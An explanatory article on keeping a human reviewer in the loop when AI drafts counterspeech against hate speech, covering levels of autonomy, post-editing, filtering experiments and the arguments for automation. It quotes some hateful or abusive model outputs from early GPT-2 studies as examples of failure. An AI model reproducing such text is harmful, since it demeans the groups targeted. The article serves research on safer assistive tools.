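# Keeping a person in the loop when AI writes sensitive text

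## What it means to keep a person in the loop

An AI writing tool keeps a person in the loop when someone must approve, edit or reject each machine-written text before it goes out. Makers of such tools often do this for sensitive text, which can harm a person or group if it is false, hostile or badly judged. Examples include an answer to a patient, a message to someone in distress and a reply to hate speech. Much of the research concerns replies to hate speech.

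*Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages* (Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues, 2021) includes two replies to a message whose writer thinks the world would be better off without Muslims and accuses them of killing and raping children. One reply says that the world would be a much darker place without Muslims, and points to the doctors, scientists, philanthropists and employers among them. The other calls the writer stupid and says they belong in hell. Both replies side with Muslims, but Chung and colleagues accept only the first. The abusive reply can itself do harm. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) warns that badly worded replies can reinforce the hateful story or come across as dismissive.

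The acceptable reply is counterspeech (many papers say "counter-narrative"), a non-hostile reply that challenges hate speech. Some non-governmental organisations (NGOs) train staff and volunteers to write it. These operators look for hateful conversations and report or answer them, mostly from fake profiles for their own safety. If a machine had written both replies and shown them to an operator, each would be a draft and the two together would be candidates. The operator would be the reviewer, who decides whether to send, change or discard them.

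Abuse is the easiest problem for a reviewer to catch. An invented figure in a courteous reply, such as a claim that half the country's surgeons are Muslim, is also harmful but harder to spot. Bad judgement is harder still, because people disagree about it. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, gave their model NGO guidelines that recommend empathy with the fears that may lie behind hateful remarks. But when Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, tested a tool with a built-in preference for empathy, some participants, particularly members of the group under attack, found its formulaic sympathy for the attacker false or even invalidating.

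### Why one prompt gives good and bad drafts

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to estimate the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Here, it starts from a prompt containing the hateful message and an instruction to answer it politely. The software picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this random picking, called sampling, as the ordinary reason ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question. Suppose the first word is "The" nine times in ten and "You" one time in ten (invented numbers). A reply that starts with "You" is more likely to be about the hateful writer than about Muslims. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, one unlucky pick can change the direction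 of the whole reply.

Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, as Thinking Machines explain, hosted models give varying answers, because the number of other requests on the server changes the order in which it adds up rounded numbers. Predictable wording also has drawbacks. *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2022) compared a method that searches for the likeliest sequence of words with three that involve randomness, using models of the GPT-2 generation. Experts found the predictable replies more suitable (3.9 out of 5, against 3.1 to 3.3), but these were less specific, about twice as repetitive, and slightly worse on an automatic measure of toxicity. Models have improved enormously since, but the trade-off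 remains. Schmidt and Koch set the temperature of a far larger model to 1.0 to get varied suggestions, and their participants still often called the results generic.

When a model samples its answers at random, even a very rare bad output can eventually appear if the same prompt is run enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most probable answer, but 74 per cent at least once over 10,000 random tries. Because the requests asked for harmful content, these figures don't measure how often a request for a polite reply goes wrong.

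### Six divisions of labour

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can decide how much a system does without its user, independently of how capable the system is. The same model could therefore operate at any level in the following list, which runs from the most human involvement to the least.

1. The person writes and the machine comments. The operator types an angry answer to the message about Muslims; the tool marks the insult and suggests mentioning doctors and scientists. She takes the advice or ignores it, and every word that goes out is hers. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, tested a system for answering vaccine-sceptical posts in which one button works roughly like this, giving the writer a hint about facts or arguments. Other buttons in the same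 system revise the text itself, which already belongs further down.

2. The machine offers candidates and the person chooses. Both replies appear on the screen and the operator picks the one about doctors. The platform that Chung and colleagues built showed four suggestions and an empty box for operators who liked none of them, although it retrieved the suggestions from a collection of human-written replies and generated nothing. The browser tool of Schmidt and Koch generates three, after the user has typed in some ideas of their own.

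3. The machine drafts and the person edits. The operator receives one reply, spots the invented figure about surgeons, deletes it and sends the rest. Martone and colleagues had 23 fact-checkers and NGO operators revise drafts in this way. One draft answered somebody who had cited Barack Obama in support of stricter border checks. The expert added that the remark dated from 2005, when Obama was a senator, and cut a closing sentence about the contributions of immigrants because it did not fit the fact-checkers' guidelines.

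4. The machine drafts and the person only approves. The same draft arrives with two buttons, send and discard. The operator can no longer take out the figure about surgeons. She has to let it through or throw away a reply that is otherwise good.

5. The machine sends and people check afterwards. The reply is already standing under the hateful post when a supervisor reads it the next morning. Deleting it spares later readers, but the writer of the post and anyone who was following the exchange may have seen it.

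6. The machine sends unchecked. If the draft happens to be the abusive one, it stays up until somebody complains. Li and colleagues observe that much of the work on AI and counterspeech has gone towards automation of this sort, with bots that confront objectionable posts directly.

The first four arrangements keep a person in the loop. The last two are autonomous sending, in which the system sends text that no person has approved individually. Real tools can combine several steps. Users of Schmidt and Koch's tool, for example, contribute ideas, choose and edit for a single reply. The list also describes what a tool allows, which may differ from what people do with it. An operator who can edit the text but always just presses "send" is only approving. More human involvement doesn't guarantee a safer text, since the person most involved may be the one who would have written the abusive reply.

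Scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their "operator" is any user who directs the system's work, and the term has no connection to NGOs. Their "approver" needs to approve actions only in risky situations specified beforehand, so most of the system's actions go ahead without approval. In the fourth arrangement above, by contrast, the approver of sensitive text sees every message.

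### Where the arrangement comes from

Translators worked this way well before anyone tried it on hate speech. In post-editing, a machine translates a text and a person corrects the result instead of translating from scratch. Counterspeech researchers adopted the practice and its measure, the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which is the number of edits to a draft divided by the number of words in the final text. They also adopted a rule of thumb, cited by Chung and colleagues, that correcting a draft with an HTER above about 0.4 takes as much work as writing a new one.

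The analogy with translation is weaker than it looks, because a translator can check the draft against a source text, while the operator answering the message about Muslims has no such original. Many different replies would do. *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini, 2020) calls it unrealistic to collect every possible answer to a hateful message. The operator also can't use the hateful message to check the figure about surgeons, so she has to know it, look it up or trust the machine. A low edit rate can therefore mean either that the draft was good or that she missed a mistake.

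The second ancestor is the author-reviewer model of text generation, for which Tekiroğlu and colleagues cite work by Jon Oberlander and Chris Brew from 2000 and by Ruli Manurung and colleagues from 2008. In this model, an author produces a text with the right content and a reviewer checks that it meets quality standards. In Tekiroğlu and colleagues' 2020 version, a language model was the author, people or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) filtered its output, and NGO operators then accepted, edited or discarded what was left. They called the filter the "reviewer", but it is clearer to call it a pre-filter and keep "reviewer" for the person with the final say. That person is the essential part of what Tekiroğlu and colleagues called a "Human–computer cooperation paradigm" in their 2022 study.

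### Compared with what?

Whether human review makes sensitive text safer depends on what would have happened without it. The machine might have sent the same draft by itself (autonomous sending), or the operator might have written the reply without a machine draft (unaided writing).

Human review can catch most of the harmful text a tool drafts and still let through more than the person would have written alone. Suppose a machine drafts 100 replies, ten of them harmful, and the operator catches seven. Review has prevented most of the harm, but three harmful replies still go out. If the same operator would have written only one harmful reply in 100 without the tool, using it has tripled the number. A developer who measured only how many harmful drafts the operator caught could truthfully report that review prevented most of the harm, and miss this increase.

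The natural way to compare human review with autonomous sending is to look at drafts before and after review, and Martone and colleagues have a set of these. About 40 per cent of their model's replies were adequate as they stood, and the experts' edits made the replies more natural, more complete and closer to the guidelines. The reviewers evidently changed a lot, but how much harm they removed is less clear, because deleting a stilted phrase and deleting a false claim both count as edits. A better measure would be the detection rate, the share of harmful drafts that the reviewer notices and then corrects or discards.

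Unaided writing is a harder baseline to define because it depends so much on the writer. In 2020, Tekiroğlu and colleagues sampled 100 replies to hate speech from each of three collections. Fifty of the replies from social media were hostile, but none of those written by NGO operators or by paid crowd workers with brief instructions were. A tool therefore has almost no hostility to remove from a trained operator's replies, so the case for giving her one has to rest on speed, volume or the strain of the job. Any harmful draft she misses is a net loss in safety. A tool has much more room to improve an angry bystander's replies. One participant in Schmidt and Koch's study said they were "not really nice" when replying to people on social media, and thought the tool would help people like them.

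Measurements of that help are still limited. In Schmidt and Koch's study, ten participants' replies scored 4.20 out of 5 for non-toxicity with the tool and 3.87 without it, but everyone wrote unaided first and then answered the same messages again with the tool, and the raters barely agreed with one another. Li and colleagues ran a much stronger experiment, randomly assigning 550 people to write with or without AI. Those with AI rated the effectiveness of their own replies at 5.98 to 6.16 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.69 for those without it. This is decent evidence that people feel they write better with help, but it has little bearing on harm, because a reply can seem persuasive to its writer and still be wrong.

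A study's baseline is also easy to misidentify. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) compares 360 machine-written replies with 180 from each of two expert collections and reports similar safety scores from automatic classifiers. It describes both collections as written by trained NGO operators, but GPT-2 and three expert reviewers produced one of them, Multitarget CONAN, as Tekiroğlu and colleagues explain in their 2022 study. Half of the baseline presented as human writing therefore consists of reviewed machine drafts. The classifiers detect harmful language such as toxicity, insults and threats, so they are not designed to catch a polite reply that contains a made-up figure about surgeons.

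## Why these tools are built to assist rather than act alone

Counterspeech researchers commonly say that their models should not post replies by themselves. In the ethics section of their 2022 study, Tekiroğlu and colleagues wrote that such models are not meant for autonomous use, because even the best can produce inappropriate or negative language. In their "Human–computer cooperation paradigm", the model instead gives NGO operators varied candidate replies, which helps the operators respond somewhat faster.

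A year earlier, Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021) had come to the same view in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech*, while working on the problem of models inventing facts. Their GPT-2 model had answered a complaint about a Muslim invasion by claiming that the UK had 16,938,000 Muslims, when official figures gave just over three million. To make such errors rarer, they had software search news and Wikipedia articles, pick out five relevant sentences and pass them to the model with the hateful message. Three operators from the NGO Stop Hate UK rated the new replies to anti-Muslim messages more suitable than plain GPT-2's (3.02 out of 5 against 2.67), though the test used passages that an expert had already used to write a reply. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini still wanted a "human moderator" to make the final decision.

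Researchers have continued to design these tools to assist people rather than act alone, even though the underlying models have changed almost completely. Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023), in *Weigh Your Own Words*, intended their GPT-2 systems only for settings where a person can check and correct each reply. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) still rules out autonomous use because language models may produce biased, harmful or inaccurate replies. When these papers give a reason, it is that models make mistakes. That reason becomes weaker as models improve, but the wider literature offers several others, which better models affect differently.

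### Mistakes and what one of them costs

Early models made many mistakes. Tekiroğlu and colleagues tested five models, keeping only the one draft in every 20 that most resembled a reference reply. Two trained annotators then chose which of these drafts they would edit and use in a real case. They accepted 84 per cent of the drafts from the best model and 64 per cent from the worst. Extra training did not always help. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini noticed that GPT-2 sometimes wrote fragments of abuse, so they trained one version to tell replies apart from hate speech. That version answered a message about Jews inheriting malevolence through their blood with "All that is wrong is that we cannot accept that violence is necessary."

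Martone and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and much of their experts' editing went into style. For example, NGO operators kept deleting the phrase "it's important to recognize", which a current model is very unlikely to write. Six raters then compared the most heavily edited replies with the original drafts. They preferred the expert's version about two-thirds of the time and the machine's about a third, both for following the guidelines and for sounding natural, although they often disagreed with one another.

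The argument from error also shows only that something should check a model's output, and a second model could do that. For now, relying on one is risky. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' agreement with human judgements varies widely by model, dataset and quality criterion. In its own tests, agreement improved substantially in some set-ups when the researchers turned the scores into comparisons between two replies. If machine judges become dependable, the risk of error will no longer be a reason to have a person do the checking. Human reviewers are also useful as a check only if they notice the model's mistakes, which they do not always do.

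Even a low error rate can be too high if a bad message does more harm than a good one does good. Suppose, as an invented example, that one abusive reply undoes the benefit of 50 decent ones. Sending replies without human review then does net harm if more than one in 51 (about 2 per cent) is abusive. Better models lower the error rate, but they don't change the ratio of harm to benefit, which depends on who reads the reply and how it affects them.

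*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), a review of 90 papers, describes some of the damage but doesn't estimate its size. A toxic reply can hurt the people it was supposed to defend and provoke the attacker into further abuse. If a system mistakes an innocent remark for hate speech, its reply shames the speaker in public. Some speakers run this risk more than others. The review cites evidence that a widely used toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw is more likely to flag African American English and less likely to flag anti-Black language. An operator who reads the original message can stop even a well-written reply to someone who said nothing hateful.

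Scale makes the asymmetry worse, because a faulty instruction or a wrong figure in a reference document can put the same mistake into thousands of replies before anybody notices, whereas an operator who misjudges a post sends one bad reply. As models improve, the argument for human review based on the harm mistakes do therefore weakens more slowly than the argument based only on how often they happen.

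### What the model doesn't know about the post

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, held focus groups with five NGOs that work on online gender-based violence. They showed participants real hateful posts, mostly from X, and asked how best to respond. The participants wanted to know a good deal about each post before they settled on a response:

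- How old is it? A reply to an old post can bring it new attention.
- How many people have seen and shared it? The answer helps them weigh the good a reply might do against their own safety.
- Who wrote it, how many followers does that person have, and do they post such things regularly?
- Does the writer know the target?

The right reply depends on who the attacker is, what kind of attack it is, and which charity is responding. Participants from two of the NGOs favoured sarcasm or shaming for a writer with a large following, but a kinder tone for someone with a small one, who might be a young person becoming radicalised. By this reasoning, a message wishing for a world without Muslims needs a different reply if it comes from a politician with a million followers than if it comes from a 15-year-old with twelve. Two other NGOs described attacks in small communities and ethnic minorities, where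 the attacker often knows the woman targeted and spreads lies or private images to isolate her. These attacks need a very different reply from dogpiling, in which a crowd turns on one person. Some charities forbid their staff to engage with attackers at all.

These five organisations all deal with one kind of abuse, and others may work differently. But most software can't make such distinctions. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) notes that most systems work mainly from the toxic message itself. Dinkar and colleagues found that existing counterspeech datasets lack this sort of information about the hateful post, and that about 43 per cent of the works they reviewed did not mention which group the hate speech attacked.

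Developers can fix much of this by giving the model more data, without waiting for a better model. The platform already records a post's age, its views and its writer's follower count, and software can add these to the prompt. *Contextualized Counterspeech* tests this approach with user profiles, the surrounding conversation and community norms, and finds that the resulting replies can be more persuasive than generic ones. Missing context is therefore becoming a weaker reason to keep a person involved, but some of the problem will remain, because no profile field records that the writer is the target's former partner.

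Adding a person doesn't automatically supply the context the model lacks. If the screen shows only the hateful message and a draft, the operator has no more information than the model. Several of the NGOs' questions also concern whether to reply at all, and a tool that opens with a draft skips that decision. Experienced counterspeakers put a lot of work into it. One interviewed for *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (Mun, Buerger and colleagues, 2024) spent up to two hours looking for good places to step in.

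### Whose voice it is

Mun and colleagues interviewed ten people who had systematically responded to hate speech for two to ten years, and surveyed 342 ordinary social media users, nearly all in the United States. Many interviewees regarded counterspeech as a moral duty. One warned that a reply "loses all credibility" once people realise that a bot wrote it. Another was moved by the thought that somebody was supporting them. A survey participant didn't want AI involved in something so important to their morality.

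These objections still apply when the AI writes well. Targets of an attack take comfort partly from knowing that a stranger took the trouble to step in, and an automatic reply can't give them that, however well worded it is. Better writing might even make matters worse, since readers who know how fluent machines have become may start to doubt sincere replies too.

The evidence is mixed on whether readers are swayed by who is speaking. The 2023 review by Chung and colleagues describes a study by Kevin Munger in which the success of counterspeech depended on the speaker's identity and status, and another by Bélanger and colleagues in which the content mattered more than the source.

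The argument is strongest for counterspeakers who reply under their own names. NGO operators mostly use fake profiles, so their readers are already mistaken about who is replying, although a person did decide to reply. A reply that an operator approves with one click contains hardly more of her voice than one the software posts by itself, so if voice is the reason for keeping a person involved, she has to do some of the writing. Participants in Schmidt and Koch's study connected their sense of agency with contributing ideas, choosing among suggestions and revising the result. Even so, they rated naturalness worst of five aspects of their relationship to the finished text.

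The activists whom Mun and colleagues interviewed were interested in software that would find hate speech or speed up their work, but they wanted to control the replies to it. The survey participants were more open to heavy involvement by AI, and some endorsed full automation. Some liked the idea that replies would come from AI rather than from them personally, so nobody could retaliate against them.

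Labelling automatic replies would at least be honest with readers. In one of Dinkar and colleagues' focus groups, young survivors of gender-based violence all agreed that machine-generated counterspeech should be labelled. But a label also tells every reader that the reply is automatic, which, according to the interviewee above, destroys its credibility. Mun and colleagues recommend disclosure for bots but consider it less clear how much people should disclose when they write with AI.

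### Who answers for it

One survey participant in Mun and colleagues' study welcomed AI support partly because it offered "plausible deniability", meaning they could blame the AI if something went wrong. A participant in Schmidt and Koch's study instead accepted full responsibility for the reply because it grew out of their own idea, though they knew they hadn't written every sentence. The comments come from different people using or imagining different tools, so they can't show that the design caused the difference. They do show that having a person send the text doesn't guarantee that the person will feel responsible for it.

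*The role of AI in counterspeech*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, concludes that AI can support counterspeech but cannot replace human responsibility. Better models make fewer mistakes, but however good they become, somebody still has to apologise, correct the record and decide what to change when a mistake occurs.

Accountability may not require a person to approve each message beforehand. A newspaper is responsible for its articles even though its publisher hasn't read them all, and an NGO could accept responsibility for a bot in the same way, whatever else the law may require. Approval can also make someone responsible in name only. An operator who clicks "send" several hundred times a day, with no time to look anything up, is easy to blame for errors she had no real chance of catching. So accountability justifies keeping a person in the loop only if that person has the time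 and the power to change the outcome.

One of Mun and colleagues' interviewees had a related worry about how automation affects activism. This person observed that online petitions were once rare but now arrive constantly and leave people feeling that they have already contributed. Counterspeech that takes no effort could have the same effect.

### Misuse

Tekiroğlu and colleagues worried that users might get their models to write hateful messages, because the models were trained on pairs of hateful messages and replies. They chose training data in which the hateful messages are simple and stereotyped, which left the models little variety to reproduce. They also released models only on request and for research, and withheld the two that had done best overall, GPT-2 and its conversational relative DialoGPT.

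Such precautions made sense when a research group had to build its own counterspeech model. But Schmidt and Koch only had to send instructions and examples to a general-purpose Llama model whose weights are public, and anyone with worse intentions can do the same. Chung and colleagues warn in their 2023 review that the same methods could silence speech other than hate speech, and Mun and colleagues point out that authoritarian governments could turn counterspeech on dissidents. A dissident may well give up if every post draws 200 polite rebuttals within a minute.

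The need to prevent abuse grows as models improve, but it is a poor argument for human review, because a malicious person who operates the tool is also its reviewer. Requiring approval for each message can at most slow the abuse, since flooding a discussion then takes many people instead of one.

### The case for letting the machine send

The volume of hate speech is an argument against this approach. Tekiroğlu and colleagues say that NGO operators cannot answer all of it by hand, and assistance falls far short of solving that problem. The experts in Martone and colleagues' study needed 44 hours to revise 324 drafts, or about eight minutes each, although they also had to check documents and mark the passages that supported each reply. Participants in Schmidt and Koch's study took 3.88 minutes per reply with the tool and 2.52 without it. At those rates, one person would need nearly 130 hours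 to answer 2,000 hateful comments with the tool, and 84 hours without it.

The work also harms the people who do it. One of Mun and colleagues' interviewees said that it sometimes gets to be too much, and Tekiroğlu and colleagues limited how long their annotators could read hateful material each day. In their 2023 review, Chung and colleagues expect assistive tools to reduce the strain. But a reviewer who is given a draft still has to read the hateful message to judge whether the draft is a good reply. If drafts make her faster, she may read more hateful messages in a shift than before. Only a system that sends replies without her review would spare her from reading them.

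Waiting for human approval can also harm the target of an attack, who sees the abuse and no answer to it. The age of a post is the first item on the NGOs' list, and every post gets older in a review queue. By the time the operator reaches a post, replying may do more harm than staying silent. The 2023 review compares automated counterspeech to the help of a Good Samaritan, whom many legal systems protect when a well-meant rescue goes wrong. On this view, a prompt but imperfect reply is better than none.

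Some people who know the subject well also support automation. *Intervening Against Online Hate Speech*, a research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, proposes automated counterspeech as a supplement to deleting posts, which has practical and ethical problems. The brief describes getting bystanders to join in as particularly promising. Dinkar and colleagues want research to listen more to NGOs, but they still suggest that dogpiling may require counterspeech at scale, with quantity ahead of quality. A woman facing 500 attackers may be better off with 100 passable replies right away than with five excellent ones a day later.

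All of these arguments depend on additional replies doing some good, and the evidence for that is mixed. The 2023 review cites work by Garland and colleagues in which organised counterspeech could be effective, while individual efforts could lead to more hate speech. It also cites a simulation by Schieb and Preuss in which a small group of counterspeakers could be effective if there were few hateful speakers and many onlookers without a strong opinion. If that holds outside the simulation, operators can make a difference without matching the volume of hate. bidt warns that automated replies can flood a discussion and cause mistrust or backlash. Field experiments with bots can test these claims more directly than surveys or simulations.

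Ordinary users seem to share the doubt. Mun and colleagues asked survey participants why they had sometimes not responded to hate speech they saw, and let them choose more than one reason.

| Reason for not responding | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Thought a response would have no impact | 73% |
| Feared anger, hateful messages or threats | 31% |
| Did not know what to say | 22% |
| Did not have enough time | 21% |
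| Did not know how to say it | 17% |

Any writing tool mainly addresses the last three. A tool that sends replies on its own would also address the fear, because nobody would have to put their name to the reply. Neither kind of tool gives people reason to believe that replying works.

The case for letting a tool act alone is strongest when the abuse is unmistakable, the replies are simple and speed matters, as in a dogpile of plain insults, and weakest when the attacker knows the target or the reply depends on disputed facts. An NGO could reasonably automate replies to the first kind of abuse and keep a person involved in the second. But a person or a program would have to sort the posts first, and a dogpile can easily include someone who knows the target, such as a former partner.

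### A principle that few studies put into practice

Researchers often say that their models are for operators, but Dinkar and colleagues found that operators had become less involved in counterspeech research. They reviewed 74 computer-science publications found through a search in March 2025. In early projects, NGO workers wrote replies or corrected machine drafts. Later projects increasingly ran automated pipelines on the data from those early projects. Nearly half of the works reused an existing dataset, and two thirds of these relied on some version of CONAN, a collection that began with replies by NGO operators in 2019. By the reviewers' count, researchers had consulted the people affected in six works and had consulted or perhaps included them in four more.

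Some of this drift is hard to see because papers use the word "expert" for different people. In some papers it means an NGO worker who answers hate speech for a living, and in others a researcher in computing or linguistics. In 26 of the works, the authors themselves or other academics annotated or judged the replies. The drift is understandable, since work with NGOs takes money and contacts, and one team reported using paid crowd workers because it lacked direct access to operators. Martone and colleagues' study, which appeared after the review, shows that working with NGO operators is still possible.

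Reusing old data also creates a technical problem. Most of the popular datasets date from before large language models were widely used, and Dinkar and colleagues suspect that some commercial models were trained on them. Such a model may do well on a test because it has memorized the answers, which would make it look readier to work alone than it is.

The works in which the reviewers found no involvement of affected people include the 2022 study by Tekiroğlu and colleagues and the 2023 study by Bonaldi and colleagues. In both studies, trained annotators rated finished texts, but the researchers did not observe any operators deciding whether to send them.

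## Producing candidate texts and filtering them before a person sees them

In 2020, Tekiroğlu and colleagues timed NGO operators as they decided what to do with machine drafts. The operators were helping to build a dataset, so none of the replies went to a real attacker. The model was a version of GPT-2 that nobody would choose for this job today, so the study is no longer a useful guide to the quality of drafts. But it compared several ways of filtering drafts before operators saw them, and its figures show how a filter that saves the operators' time can still waste labour overall.

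### The pipeline of 2020

The author in this pipeline was a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained it further on 5,366 pairs of a hateful message and a reply, from a collection in which NGO operators had written the replies. Given a new hateful message, the model generated a reply, followed by more hateful messages and replies to them. The researchers discarded the first reply and kept the 2,700 generated pairs.

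Most of these pairs were poor. One pair began with the claim that Europe is civilised and Muslims should not stay there. The draft reply agreed about Europe and added that "Muslims cannot excel at anything". The researchers therefore tried three pre-filters, two of which used the same scores. Two non-experts rated each pair by intuition, from 0 (unsuitable) to 3 (extremely good). The strict filter kept a pair only if both people gave it at least 2. The lenient filter required at least 1 from both, a score that meant the reply might need small changes.

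The remaining pre-filter was a classifier trained on 1,373 good pairs and 1,373 bad ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 74 per cent of the pairs it passed were good, and it passed 73 per cent of the good pairs.

Five operators then judged 80 pairs each, including 20 from each filter and 20 unfiltered. They approved a reply if it was perfect, edited it if they could turn it into a good answer, and discarded it if it was irrelevant or needed complete rewriting.

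### What the filters saved and what they cost

In the table, a pair counts as usable if the operator approved or edited it. A higher repetition score means the same short phrases recur more often across the replies.

| What the operators worked from | Share of drafts passed on | Non-expert time per draft passed on | Operator time per usable pair | Share usable | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
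| Nothing (unaided writing) | – | – | 480 s | – | 2.72 |
| Unfiltered drafts | 100% | – | 76 s | 45% | 3.56 |
| Lenient human filter | 33% | 215 s | 72 s | 54% | 4.31 |
| Classifier | 40% | – | 68 s | 63% | 4.48 |
| Strict human filter | 10% | 703 s | 49 s | 72% | 5.70 |

Having drafts at all saves by far the most time, although the 480 seconds for unaided writing come from an earlier project and the operators in this experiment never wrote without drafts. Multiplying operator time by the usable share gives the time operators spent on each pair they looked at, between 34 and 43 seconds in every condition. So the filters helped mainly by reducing the number of bad drafts operators saw, and good drafts did not become much quicker to approve.

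The strict filter looks best only if the non-experts' time is left out. Each score took about 35 seconds, and each pair needed two. Only one pair in ten passed, so each pair that reached an operator took about 700 seconds of non-expert time. Operators then discarded 28 per cent of those pairs, so each usable pair took roughly 976 seconds of non-expert time and 49 of operator time. That is 17 minutes in total, against eight minutes for unaided writing. The same calculation for the lenient filter gives 470 seconds, almost exactly the time unaided writing takes.

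Two non-experts spent 70 seconds checking a pair that an operator could deal with in about 40, so at those speeds human filtering takes more labour than it saves, however good or bad the drafts are. An NGO with many volunteers and very few trained operators might accept that, but it would also be shifting exposure to hateful text from the operators to the volunteers.

Once trained, the classifier filters pairs without human work, although its training partly used the non-experts' scores. Compared with no filter, it saved operators only eight seconds per usable pair, which could be chance because each operator saw just 20 pairs per condition. The rise in the share of usable pairs, from 45 to 63 per cent, is more convincing.

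That share also matters more in real work than in this experiment, because an operator who discards a draft still needs a reply to that particular post, while someone building a dataset can move on to the next pair. If the operator gets one draft per post and writes her own reply whenever she discards it, she would need about five minutes per post at the unfiltered rates, instead of 76 seconds. With drafts as good as those that passed the strict filter, she would need just under three minutes.

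### Why the safest drafts are the vaguest

Repetition rose with filtering and was highest after the strict human filter. Tekiroğlu and colleagues found many more generic replies, such as "This is not true," among those that had passed. Two people can easily agree that such a reply is suitable because it fits almost any hateful message and, unlike a specific argument, contains nothing for either of them to object to.

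Different filters passed very different answers to the message about civilised Europe. One reply that passed the strict filter was "How can you say that about an entire faith of 1.6 billion people?" One that the classifier passed described Muslims' part in European institutions since the Middle Ages and in nineteenth-century politics. The second answer is more interesting, but somebody has to check its historical claims, which the classifier could not do.

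Like the human filter, versions of the classifier that passed very few unusable pairs tended to favour replies like "Evidence please?", so the researchers chose one that was also good at finding the rest of the usable pairs. They wanted variety because an operator who keeps repeating the same arguments loses credibility.

A setting inside the model can have the same effect as a filter. In 2022, Tekiroğlu and colleagues compared several methods of generating replies, including a predictable one called beam search, which keeps the five most probable unfinished texts at each step and ends with the most probable complete reply it has found. Its replies were suitable but repetitive, and scored 2.50 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 2.65 to 2.72 for the methods that involve randomness. Annotators would have used 83 per cent of the beam search replies as a starting point, compared with 72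 to 76 per cent of the others, but picked them as the best reply only slightly more often.

The choice of model made a similar difference. Facebook's BART model scored higher than GPT-2 for suitability (3.79 against 3.56), but its replies were less specific and nearly three times as repetitive. Tekiroğlu and colleagues use "safer" to mean that predictable replies are hard to fault, not that they are less toxic.

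Training a model on its reviewers' decisions can make the problem worse. In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) first trained GPT-2 on 880 pairs from 20 NGO experts. Three interns with two weeks of training then approved, edited or discarded the model's new pairs and checked any facts in them. After about every 500 accepted pairs, the researchers retrained the model on everything collected so far.

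Over four rounds, the share of pairs that the reviewers accepted without changes rose from 1.5 to 10.9 per cent. The share they edited rose from 35.8 to 50.1 per cent, and the edits became lighter. But the replies also became more repetitive and added less that was new, and some target groups appeared more often at the expense of others. The reviewers noticed that the pairs they left unchanged were short and rather stereotyped, such as "you cannot say this about an entire religion". One would expect this if easily approved phrases went back into the training data and the model then produced them more often.

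Fanton and colleagues then used outside material to restore the variety. They gave the model hateful statements from another dataset, told it which group to write about, or first trained it on 128,178 pairs of opposing arguments from the debating website Kialo. A version that combined all three methods produced the most novel pairs. Reviewers could use more of its pairs than before, but they also had to do more editing, changing 66 per cent of everything they saw. They accepted no more than 6.4 per cent of the pairs from any new version without changes.

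Skill in arguing wasn't enough either. A model trained only on the Kialo arguments answered a call to kill all Jews by suggesting that one could convert them to another religion instead.

### Stored replies, new replies and mixtures of the two

A tool can avoid many of a model's mistakes by retrieving replies that people have already written. The software compares the hateful message with those in a collection and shows the operator the replies to the closest matches, as the NGO platform of Chung and colleagues did. If people have checked the collection, abuse and invented figures should be rare. But a good reply can be wrong for the post the operator is answering, and a figure that was correct in 2019 may be out of date. Operators who use the same collection will also repeat one another word for word.

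Published replies also carry a security risk. Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*, decided not to collect operators' real conversations because attackers could search for the published text and find the undercover accounts behind it. An operator who posts a stored reply from a public dataset takes a similar risk.

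Their study also gives some idea of how much work people save by reusing stored text. They produced fictitious conversations between an attacker and an operator in 19 ways, and trained reviewers corrected the results. When software joined stored pairs of hateful messages and replies, the reviewers deleted 12 per cent of the turns and the edit rate (HTER) was 0.175. When it reworded stored replies, the edit rate was 0.360. Models that wrote the whole conversation themselves did worst. Reviewers deleted 41 per cent of their turns, and the edit rate was 0.448, above the level at which starting again is about as quick as correcting. These models sometimes wrote hateful text where the reply should have been.

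The gap overstates the advantage of retrieval, because the reviewers were told to leave the stored replies alone where possible and adjust the attacker's lines to fit them. Pairs joined at random needed only slightly more editing than pairs joined by the best matching method (0.141 against 0.134). The result therefore confirms that human-written replies need little correction, but it can't show how well software picks a stored reply for a new post.

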